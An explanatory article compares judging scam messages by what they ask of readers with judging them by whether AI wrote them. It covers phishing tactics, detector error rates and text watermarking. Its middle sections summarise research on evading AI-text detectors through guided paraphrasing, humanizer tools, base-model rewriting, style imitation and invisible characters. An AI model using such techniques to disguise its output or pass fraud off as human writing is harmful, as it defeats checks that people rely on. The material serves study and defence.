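# Judging harmful content by what it asks of the reader or by whether AI wrote it

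## What does it mean to judge a message by its request or by its author?

Spam filters, platform moderators and AI companies block some messages, label others and let the rest through, and anyone with a phone sorts messages by eye. A message can be judged by its authorship, meaning whether a person or an AI wrote it, or by its content, meaning what it asks readers to do and how it pressures them to do it. This distinction had little practical use when people wrote nearly everything. Now that honest senders and criminals both write with AI, the choice affects whose messages a filter stops.

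A text message about a parcel can be honest or fraudulent. Royal Mail, the UK's postal service, says in its advice on scams that it may text a recipient about a customs fee if the sender supplied their contact details, and that it also leaves a grey "Fee to Pay" card. It told the consumer group Which? that this is the only case in which it would request payment by text. An honest text might therefore say that a parcel has arrived from abroad and that the recipient can pay the £12 customs fee on Royal Mail's website. A fraudulent text might report a missed delivery and ask for a £1.45 redelivery fee within 24 hours, with a link to a copy of Royal Mail's site where criminals collect card numbers. Fake delivery problems were the most reported text scam in the United States in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection. Many people told the agency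 that they had paid a small "redelivery fee" and so given away their card or Social Security number.

Either text can come from a person or from an AI. A clerk may write the customs notice, or a chatbot may draft it for the clerk. To test the fraudulent kind, Which? asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Bard for missing-parcel texts in May 2023 and again later, and got a convincing one both times. Criminals have little need for chatbots, though. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, analysed 175,430 scam exchanges posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. The largest cluster of near-identical scripts was a postal scam, whose messages scored 96% on a measure of textual similarity and differed mainly in the name of the courier. The scripts come from phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals reuse.

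That makes four versions of the parcel text. If both tests worked perfectly, they would sort the four like this:

| Version of the text | Judged by authorship | Judged by request |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, written by a person | Let through | Let through |
| Honest, written by an AI | Flagged | Let through |
| Fraudulent, written by a person | Let through | Flagged |
| Fraudulent, written by an AI | Flagged | Flagged |

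The two tests give different results for the honest notice that an AI drafted and the fraud that a person typed. But the table makes the request test look better than it is, because it assumes the test can already tell these two messages apart when both ask for money. A filter that flagged every request for payment would also stop the genuine customs notice, so a usable request test has to check where the link leads, what details the site collects and how strongly the message pressures the reader. The table also treats fraud as the only thing worth catching, but in some settings, such as exams, people care about authorship for its own sake.

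### Requested actions and manipulation tactics

An authorship test is a rule or filter for judging content by whether a person or an AI produced it. It may use an AI-text detector, which is software that estimates from the wording alone whether an AI wrote a text. Such detectors can mislabel human writing as AI-written, or miss AI writing. A request test is a rule or filter for judging content by what it asks the reader to do and the tactics it uses. A mail server, a moderator, or a reader can apply either test.

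The requested action is the main thing a message asks its reader to do. The usual categories are following a link, opening an attachment, replying, calling a number, paying, and revealing a password or code. *Phishing Codebook* (Saka, Jain and colleagues, 2024) records the action requested in each of 503 phishing emails from 2015 to 2021. Of these, 86% asked the reader to click a link and 13% to download an attachment. All the emails came from one security researcher's inbox, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In a smaller set of recent emails from a British university, the second most common request was for a reply.

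Saka and colleagues recorded the requested action at two levels. The generic action, such as "click a link", is also found in many legitimate emails. The specific action, such as "verify account" or "get files", gives a much better idea of what the sender wants. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, refine this further by looking for the "primary explicitly requested user action" rather than the mere presence of a link or an attachment, since most companies put a link in the footer of every email even though it isn't the point of the message.

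The request for payment often comes after the action that the message itself asks for. The parcel text asks the reader to click a link, and the website then asks for a card number. In other scams that the FTC describes, a fake fraud alert tells the reader to call a number or to reply YES or NO, and someone posing as a bank employee later pressures them to move money. Lu and Butler distinguish between click-based scams, which try to extract something from a single message, and reply-based scams, which start a conversation.

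A manipulation tactic pushes the reader towards the requested action by bypassing their judgement. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PsyScam*, sorted such tactics into nine types and labelled 1,126 real scam reports with them. A caller who claims to represent a finance company is using authority, and one who says "You will be arrested!" is using fear. A message about an urgent need for 100 employees uses urgency and scarcity, which count as one type. The offer of a cheque to buy a new laptop and phone uses reciprocity, because it makes the target feel they owe a favour. The remaining types include promises of unlikely riches, friendliness, and starting with a small request (fill in a form) before working up to a large one (invest your savings).

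Most of these categories come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, which describe influence in general, including the kind charities and shops use. So a deadline makes a message manipulative only if it is false, and a reader often can't tell whether it is. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of AI-written phishing emails, participants explained what had made an email seem credible or suspicious. Of the mentions that took a view of urgency or pressure, 52.4% counted it in the email's favour and 47.6% counted it against the email. Some participants thought a 48-hour limit looked realistic, while one wanted to know why there was any pressure at all.

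Not all phishing emails pressure the reader. Saka and colleagues found urgency in 35% of their phishing emails and threatening language in 44%. The two overlapped heavily, so nearly half of the emails had neither. To catch those, a filter would have to rely on the requested action, other tactics, or something outside the text.

### Three meanings of provenance

Provenance means where content came from. The word can refer to whether an AI or a person wrote the content, who sent it, or what has happened to a file since it was created. The authorship test depends only on the first of these.

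Who sent a message is a separate question from whether AI wrote it. A customs notice that Royal Mail drafts with a chatbot still comes from Royal Mail, and a criminal can impersonate Royal Mail without using AI. Impersonation is also very common. The FTC (2026) received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with reported losses of $3.5 billion. Sender authentication checks that a message really came from the domain or account it names. The standard checks for email are SPF, DKIM and DMARC. PowerDMARC's *AI Phishing Emails*, a guide from an email-authentication company, points out that fluent prose cannot influence them. Companies can also confirm which messages are theirs. *New Amazon tool helps shoppers spot fake package delivery texts* (Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Amazon will now tell customers whether a delivery text is genuine.

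A message can be malicious even when its sender is confirmed. Saka and colleagues found two phishing emails that WeTransfer and DocuSign, two legitimate document-sharing services, had actually sent. The criminals had apparently uploaded a malicious file and let the service send the notification, so the addresses and links were authentic.

A file's editing history matters mostly for pictures, audio and video. Suppose the courier attaches a photograph of the parcel on a doorstep. Content Credentials, which are signed metadata under the C2PA standard, can record which device or program made the file and how it was later edited. Someone can doctor such a photograph with ordinary software and no AI, and the company that sent it may not know.

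Because these facts are independent, an argument against using one of them as a test does not apply to the others. Someone who concludes that knowing whether AI wrote a message does not help detect fraud still has good reason to check the sender. The request test itself depends on the sender's identity, since it is sensible to pay a customs fee to Royal Mail but not to pay the same fee to a stranger.

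### False positives, base rates and likelihood ratios

Comparing the tests requires three numbers. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that a test wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all items that have the property being tested for. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a sign is among harmful items than among harmless ones. A sign with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

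Lu and Butler tested how well several AI models could tell scam texts from harmless ones. The best performer, Meta's LLaMA 3.3, missed 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless texts. It was therefore about 186 times as likely to flag a scam as it was to flag a harmless text (93.1 ÷ 0.5).

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts are scams, an assumed base rate of 1%. The model catches about 93 of them and also flags about 50 of the 9,900 harmless texts, so 65% of its 143 flags are correct. Multiplying the starting odds of a scam, 1 to 99, by the likelihood ratio of 186 gives the same result, odds of 186 to 99. If only 10 of the 10,000 texts were scams, the same model would catch about 9 and still flag about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong.

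A high false positive rate does far more damage. Another model in the comparison, Mistral Fraud, flagged 60.2% of the harmless texts. Even if it caught every scam, its likelihood ratio would be at most 1.7, and in the example it would stop nearly 6,000 harmless messages to catch at most 100 scams.

An AI-text detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, while a fraud filter's is the share of harmless messages it flags, whoever wrote them. The two are easy to confuse. A detector that never makes a mistake about authorship has a false positive rate of zero as a test of authorship. But if half of all honest senders draft their messages with AI, the same detector used as a fraud filter wrongly flags half of all honest messages. If 80% of scammers use AI, the likelihood ratio of AI authorship is 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6. These percentages are invented, and the real ones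 would have to be measured.

The signs that a request test relies on also need likelihood ratios. Saka and colleagues found urgency in 35% of phishing emails, but a likelihood ratio also requires the percentage of honest emails that contain it, and they coded no honest emails.

### How bad grammar lost its value as a warning sign

For years people looked for bad English, a crude test that considered neither a message's request nor its author. *Avoiding phishing attacks* (2018), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that many scams originate overseas and that their spelling, grammar and punctuation are often poor. The NCSC's *Cyber Security*, an older guide for small charities, lists the same warning first among the signs of phishing. Further down, it lists signs that could form a test of the request, including veiled threats, demands to act within 24 hours and payment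 requests that seem to come from a senior colleague.

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (December 2024) warned that generative AI tools can correct human errors that might otherwise reveal a fraud, and that foreign criminals use them to translate messages for American targets. It added that synthetic content is not inherently illegal and can be difficult to identify. For pictures and video, it still recommended looking for distorted hands and unrealistic teeth, which amounts to an authorship test. It offered no such tip for written text, and instead advised readers to verify who is calling and not to send money to strangers.

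Other advice changed in the same way. Healthwell's *How To Spot A Scam*, a Northern Irish public body's version of NCSC guidance, lists authority, urgency and emotion among the signs. Royal Mail suggests four questions, none of them about grammar: did you ask for tracking updates, does the message want money or personal information, does the link look odd, and do you feel rushed?

The computer-help site Ask Leo! puts the new position most bluntly in *How Do I Tell If an Email Was Written by AI?*: "Judge it by what it asks you to do." The author has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write a friendly email offering a work-from-home job to an unemployed shop worker, and the result would pass for an ordinary recruiter's note. He concludes that readers should stop worrying about how well an email reads, and adds that honest people use AI too. But his example also shows why his test is difficult to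 apply, because the email only asks the shop worker to reply.

The new advice is also based on the assumption that AI has changed the wording of scams more than their requests. Researchers had not established this by August 2025, when *SoK* (2025) reviewed studies of AI-written phishing. Those studies had found that AI-written messages contained fewer obvious errors and often used a wider mix of persuasion techniques than messages by human scammers. *SoK* found that evidence was still limited on how these changes relate to the actions requested.

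## How reliably can software detect AI-written text, and what does rewriting do to it?

A watermark can help an authorship test if the AI company added one, but most messages have none, so AI-text detectors must work from the wording alone. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and others are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on long texts written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI. They are much less reliable on short messages and on texts that a person and an AI both worked on.

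### Scoring how predictable the words are

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After "your parcel is being held at the", it might give "depot" a probability of 40% and "zoo" almost none. An AI writes by picking mostly from the likely words, whereas people pick unlikely ones more often. A detector can therefore run a text through a language model and record the probability of each word that actually appears. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which is low when the model predicted the words well. Its logarithm is the average log-probability of the words with the sign reversed:

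log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(word 1) + … + log p(word n)]

Perplexity alone is a poor test, because it depends on the subject as well as the author. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025) describes the "Capybara Problem", a term from the developers of the detector Binoculars. If someone gives an AI a strange prompt, the answer will contain unlikely words, and a detector that uses raw perplexity will classify it as human writing.

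Binoculars gets around this with two closely related models, usually Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. It computes the text's log-perplexity, then a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable the words predicted by one model at each point are under the other. The cross-perplexity gives a baseline for how unpredictable machine-written text would be on that subject. The Binoculars score is the log-perplexity divided by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. With invented numbers, for example, an ordinary delivery notice written by an AI might have a numerator of 2.4 and a denominator of 3.0, which gives a score of 0.8. An AI-written story about a capybara might have 4.0 and 5.0, which also gives 0.8, because the odd subject raises both numbers in proportion. Human writing typically scores around 1.0, and Binoculars flags anything below about 0.9.

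The detector DetectGPT changed a few words in a text and measured how far the probability of the whole text fell under a language model. The idea was that AI-written text is close to its most probable version, so almost any change makes it less probable, while changes to human writing can raise or lower its probability. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, note that its successor, Fast-DetectGPT, gets the same information from a single pass of the model. It takes the log-probability of the text, subtracts the average for the alternatives the model would have produced, and divides by the standard deviation for those alternatives. A high score suggests that an AI wrote the text.

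Neither method needs examples of writing from the AI that it is trying to detect, and both are free to use.

### Trained classifiers and general-purpose models

A developer builds a trained classifier by collecting texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, did this with BERT and four similar networks. They added a final layer with two outputs to each network and trained it on answers that people and ChatGPT had given to the same questions. They first matched the answers for length, because ChatGPT's tended to be longer and a classifier could have scored well just by counting words. For a new text, the classifier gives a probability that AI wrote it, and the user chooses the threshold above which the text counts as AI-written.

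Their classifiers scored at least 0.994 on AUROC when tested on further answers from the same collection. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every classifier did worse on a second collection, which had different questions and used answers from a different AI. So a trained classifier's accuracy depends heavily on its training data and how recently it was trained.

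Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors whose makers keep the details private. According to Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Pangram's developers use "hard negative mining", in which they search for human texts that the current version gets wrong and train the next version on them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) adds that Pangram divides a text into segments and scores each one before giving an overall label. Accounts of GPTZero differ. The research group Epoch AI describes it as relying on perplexity and "burstiness", meaning how much perplexity varies across the text, while Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, call it a supervised neural classifier.

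A user can also ask a chatbot. The literary magazine Granta asked Claude in May 2026, when critics accused the eventual winner of a short story prize of using AI, and many people mocked the magazine for it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, argue that Granta was only a few months early. They gave ten models a single prompt and one document at a time, using 36,427 documents that averaged around 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. In a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had correctly identified who wrote the prose only 55% of the time. One of the authors works for Pangram's maker, which makes it more notable that they found a cheaper rival. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

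The reasons these models generate can also be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date before 2022 in a text as proof that a human wrote it. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument on human texts that an AI had since reworded.

### How often detectors flag human writing

Most measurements of false positives use texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because researchers can be confident that people wrote them. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news articles, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 2.9% of the AI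 ones. A third commercial detector, Originality.ai, flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. An older open-source classifier, trained on the output of GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human writing.

Tests of later versions used other kinds of text. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) ran Pangram 4 on 10,000 web pages from C4, a collection that predates ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 20,100 web pages from before the AI era as a control. Epoch AI chose 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

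| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | Pangram 0%, Originality 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | 10,000 | Pangram 4: none |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | Pangram 4: 2 pages; an open detector: 1,593 pages |
| Epoch AI | 495 | Pangram and GPTZero: none; Originality: 19 |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | Pangram 4.1: none; Gemini 4 Carbon: 1 |

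These are very good results, and the claim that AI detectors in general cannot be trusted on human writing is out of date. But the results apply only to particular products. The open detector in the table flagged 7.9% of pages that almost certainly contained no AI text. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports an even wider spread, with some detectors recognising every human text and others recognising none. The Decoder also points out that a detector can get a perfect score on human writing by flagging text cautiously, but miss plenty of AI text as a result.

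The false positive rate also depends on which verdict counts as an accusation. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both rarely labeled them "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" and less confident verdicts. A school that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating therefore can't rely on the low rates in the table.

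Old texts also can't show how a detector treats people writing now, some of whom may have picked up habits from the AI text they read. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged no scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Many of the recent authors had presumably used AI, so nobody knows how many of these flags were mistakes. Comparing detectors gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. The newspaper study took 1,000 recent articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human, and GPTZero gave the same label to 88.2% of them. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. One detector must be wrong in each disagreement, at least if both use the same definition of AI-written.

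### The finding about non-native writers

The evidence people most often cite against detectors is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?* that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. After the researchers had an AI revise the essays, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now did include AI help.

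A likely reason is that people writing in a second language rely on common words and familiar phrases, which a language model predicts easily. A detector that measures predictability will misclassify writing with a limited vocabulary as machine-written.

The 61.3% figure describes detectors from 2023, so it shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of Pangram or GPTZero today. It is less clear whether the gap between native and non-native writers has closed. Jabarian and Imas broke their results down by genre and length, and Epoch AI by genre, but neither reported separate results for non-native writers. Rajendhran and colleagues tested their own classifier, ProseLens, on 10,000 older documents in 24 languages and found a false positive rate of about zero. That is reassuring about languages other than English, though most of the writers were presumably using their native language. Even when the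 overall rate is very low, the rate for a small group can be much higher, so a university with many international students would do well to test a detector on those students' pre-2022 essays before using it on new ones.

### The chance that a flagged text is AI-written

Someone looking at a flagged text wants to know the chance that an AI wrote it. As with the scam filter in the previous section, that depends on the base rate, here the share of all texts that are AI-written:

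share of flags that are correct = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That is 2,400 of every 10,000 pages, leaving 7,600 without AI text. If a detector catches 97% of the AI pages, a generous assumption for pages that an AI only edited, it correctly flags 2,328. At Pangram 4's false positive rate on the control pages (2 in 20,100, or 0.01%), it also flags about one human page, so practically every flag is correct. At the open detector's rate of 7.9%, it flags about 602 human pages, and 79% of its flags are correct.

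Now suppose that only 1% of 10,000 texts are AI-written, as might be true of a small forum where most members type their own posts. The detector catches 97 of the 100 AI texts. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it flags about one human text, and 99% of its flags are correct. With a rate of 7.9%, it flags about 785 human texts, and only 11% of its flags are correct. Most of its flags were correct at that rate when more of the texts were AI-written.

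Pangram's developers, Emi and Spero (2024), measured a 9.24% false positive rate for a competitor, Originality, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They pointed out that most of the texts Originality flagged would be human-written, because AI text was still rare. AI text is no longer rare, and at the 2026 base rate for web pages, about three in four pages flagged by a detector with the same false positive rate would be AI-written.

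The size of a test also matters. If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the usual 95% upper bound). This bound is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 0.03% for the 10,000 web pages in *IdeaLens*. With a base rate of 1%, a false positive rate of 0.6% would mean about 60 wrong flags alongside the 97 correct ones.

### When an AI rewrites what a person wrote

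The tests so far mostly compare texts written entirely by people with texts written entirely by AI. Many real texts mix the two. For example, the clerk who writes the customs notice may type a rough version and ask a chatbot to tidy it up.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark for this situation. They started with 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, taken from news articles, stories and web pages. Four small open models each produced three further versions: a new text on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the model's own text. The instructions for rewriting were to keep the meaning and change the wording where possible. Perrone and Romano set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human originals, then measured how many of the other versions it flagged. These are the results for the three detectors that worked at all:

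| Detector | New text by an AI | AI text, rewritten by the same AI | Human text, rewritten by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

An AI chose the final wording in all three columns, yet the detectors missed most of the rewritten human texts. The rewritten texts apparently keep some features of the human originals. But the models changed the human texts more than they changed their own, which may explain part of the gap. Perrone and Romano did not test any commercial detectors.

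Predictability scores can fail even more badly. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had AI models from 2026 rewrite passages from US government agencies in a deliberately stereotypical AI style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they tended to rate the official originals as *more* AI-like than the rewrites. There were only 38 such passages, and official prose may be unusually predictable.

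Commercial detectors, by contrast, often flag human texts that an AI has edited, though this may not be an error. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after an AI had made minor corrections, and 94.3% after an AI had rewritten them while preserving the content. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that an AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Many publishers and universities allow that kind of editing, so someone who follows the rules can be flagged even by a detector that never flags unedited human writing.

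Whether these flags are wrong depends on what "AI-written" means. Desai and colleagues note that some benchmarks count any human text that has passed through an AI as AI prose, even if the AI changed only 2% of the words, while Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain level. It also depends on whether the term refers to the words or the ideas. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. He replied, "Of course I used AI." The *Journal*'s editorial page editor defended the piece, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own.

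Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to judge whether a document's ideas came from AI. It reduces the document to an outline, discarding most of the wording, and classifies the outline. When AI models wrote documents from detailed human outlines, IdeaLens flagged 6.8% of them and Pangram 4 flagged 92.4%. When people wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI stories, IdeaLens flagged 68% and Pangram flagged 8%. IdeaLens also flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's article, but that doesn't prove he got them from an AI. A rule against AI authorship has to specify whether it forbids AI wording or AI ideas, because the two detectors give nearly opposite results.

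### Paraphrasing and humanizing tools

Adversarial paraphrase means rewriting a text so that it keeps its meaning but a detector no longer flags it. In 2025 Cheng and colleagues published an attack in which a detector guides the rewriting. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the result, guided paraphrasing evades even detectors designed to be robust, whereas plain paraphrasing can make a text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag.

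That second finding conflicts with the older view that any paraphrase defeats a detector. Shill and Nandi ran nine open detectors on texts that a standard paraphrasing program had rewritten once. Five of the nine improved by AUROC, including Binoculars, which rose from 0.854 to 0.935. But with the threshold fixed so that 1% of human texts were flagged, all nine caught fewer AI texts than before, and Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. The two results are compatible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a filter has to use one. Shill and Nandi think the program leaves its own signature on a text as it removes the original one. So an ordinary paraphrase still gives some protection from detection, but much less than people once thought.

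Detectors also seem to respond largely to the style that assistant training produces, rather than to machine authorship in general. Xu and colleagues gave opening sentences by human authors to two versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. One was the base model, which had only learned to continue text, and the other had been further trained to act as a helpful assistant. They ran the continuations through two commercial detectors. GPTZero put the average probability that a human had written the text at 30.3% for the assistant version and 96.7% for the base model. Pangram's averages were 17.1% and 98.8%. Detectors work so well in ordinary conditions because most people use assistants, but someone who wants to avoid detection can use a base model instead. Xu and colleagues built a rewriting tool from base models that evaded both detectors better than earlier methods, though its rewrites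 lost some of the original meaning.

Asking an assistant to write in a different style also makes its text harder to detect. When Epoch AI had three leading models imitate particular authors, the commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, compared with at most 1% of those written from a plain prompt. The detectors did worst on scientific writing. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitations of science writing, though that is only 16 of 33 passages.

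Several companies sell "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Their results vary a lot. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through one called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, by contrast, fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts remained detectable after humanizing. The kind of text may explain some of this difference, since Epoch AI also found scientific writing the hardest to detect. The choice of humanizer matters too. Wang and colleagues examined the output of 11 commercial humanizers from October 2026 and scores from seven commercial detectors. The average probability the detectors gave that a person had written the text was 13% for the least effective humanizer and 96% for the most effective.

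Humanizers can also damage the text they rewrite. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived, and each tool altered at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were harmless rewordings of quoted phrases, but the share was still 11% to 58% when counting only numbers and names. A student might not notice a wrong date in an essay. A garbled courier name or fee could reveal that a parcel notice is fake, though a criminal can check 25 words by hand more easily than a student can check an essay.

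Because humanized text can evade detectors, some researchers have tried using general-purpose models to identify it. Wang and colleagues asked one such model, Jev, to say who had produced each government passage. It separated human originals from humanized rewrites with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four conventional detectors. But at its default threshold it also labeled 24% of the human originals as AI, far too many for most uses.

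People alter human texts as well, and this can cause detectors to flag them as AI-written. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human documents, a simple predictability detector that normally flagged 1% of them flagged 98%. Removing the characters before scoring brought the rate back to 1%. Any service that runs a detector should remove them first, because the affected writer couldn't see what had gone wrong.

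### Short messages

The fraudulent parcel text in the previous section would be about 25 words long. Nearly all the impressive results above come from texts many times longer. Epoch AI used passages of around 500 words, and Visokay and colleagues excluded web pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

Detectors work better on longer text because they in effect average many weak clues. If each word gives a little independent evidence, the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so it is about four and a half times as large for 25 words as for 500. Shportko and Verbitsky found that Binoculars scores separated human from AI text better as length increased, up to somewhere between 256 and 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

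Detectors fail on short texts in different ways. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, while its false positive rate stayed at 1%. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the shortened human texts as AI-written. Binoculars' performance stayed stable, which is hard to reconcile with Shportko and Verbitsky's findings. The two studies used different texts and measures, which may fully explain the discrepancy.

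Commercial detectors perform better. Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages of under 50 words. Pangram's false positive rate ranged from zero for blogs and news to 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and it missed few AI passages except in news. GPTZero had a similar false positive rate but missed far more AI passages. Originality did not score some passages because they were too short. A false positive rate of 2.5% is low for such short texts, but it is 250 times as high as 0.01%. If 1% of messages were AI-written, a detector with a 2.5% false positive rate would flag about 248 human messages in every 10,000 messages, and at most 29% of its flags would be correct.

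A classifier trained for one narrow kind of message can do reasonably well. Paubox, an email-security company, describes a pilot study at Brigham Young University in which researchers trained one on 300 personalised phishing texts, half by GPT-4 and half by students. It reached 88.7% accuracy on messages written for people who were not recipients in its training data. However, all the AI messages came from one model and one prompt, so the result shows little more than that this set contained a detectable pattern. The classifier also only separated AI phishing from human phishing, and its accuracy doesn't show whether that distinction helps anyone stop phishing.

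### How well people can tell

Russell and colleagues found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate at detecting AI-written text, even when someone has tried to disguise it. Jabarian and Imas accept this but point out that a platform can't have experts read everything.

Other people do much worse. Shportko and Verbitsky cite a study in which more than 130 participants correctly identified AI-generated text only 24% of the time, and another in which reviewers recognised 68% of AI-written scientific abstracts. These studies date from 2022 to 2024, so the participants had seen less AI writing than most readers have now, but the AI writing was also cruder.

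The Brigham Young pilot is closer to the situation of someone looking at a suspicious text message. Each of 25 volunteers answered questions about their job, hobbies and city. GPT-4 then used those answers to write six phishing texts for each volunteer, and students on a course about deception wrote another six. The volunteers judged which texts were GPT-4's and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With 300 judgements, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so they may have had no ability to tell the two apart.

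Some volunteers said that AI writes too formally, and others said that it writes too generically. Some took perfect grammar as a sign of a machine and typing errors as proof of a person. Twelve of the 25 admitted at some point that they were relying mostly on instinct. Emojis were a fairly obvious clue, since 66% of the AI messages contained them, against 2% of the students' messages. Only five volunteers mentioned emojis, and three of them thought they were a sign of a human author.

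## What can watermarks and signed file records prove?

AI-text detectors have to infer a text's origin from its style, but an AI company can make this easier by leaving evidence as its model writes. A watermark can show that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words, and a signed record attached to a file can show which program made or processed it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted both in August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Neither method helps much with a message as short as the parcel text.

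### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by picking each word at random from the likely next words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey" with much the same meaning. A random number normally decides between them, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. The choice still looks random to a reader, because the key favours "overcast" after some words and "grey" after others. But anyone with the key can work out which choice it favoured at each point and count how often the text matches those choices.

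Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament between possible next tokens. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed. It uses the seed to generate several independent sets of scores, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or 1. With three sets of scores, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, and some may be the same token. It compares them in pairs using the first set and keeps the higher-scoring candidate from each pair, breaking ties at random. It then compares the four winners in pairs using the second set, and the remaining two using the third. The final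 winner becomes the next token.

Likely words become candidates more often, so the model still chooses them more often, and a word the model would never use is never a candidate. The detector recalculates the scores for every token in a text and averages them. The average should be about a half for unmarked text and slightly higher for marked text. Running the detector takes little computation because it needs the key but not the language model.

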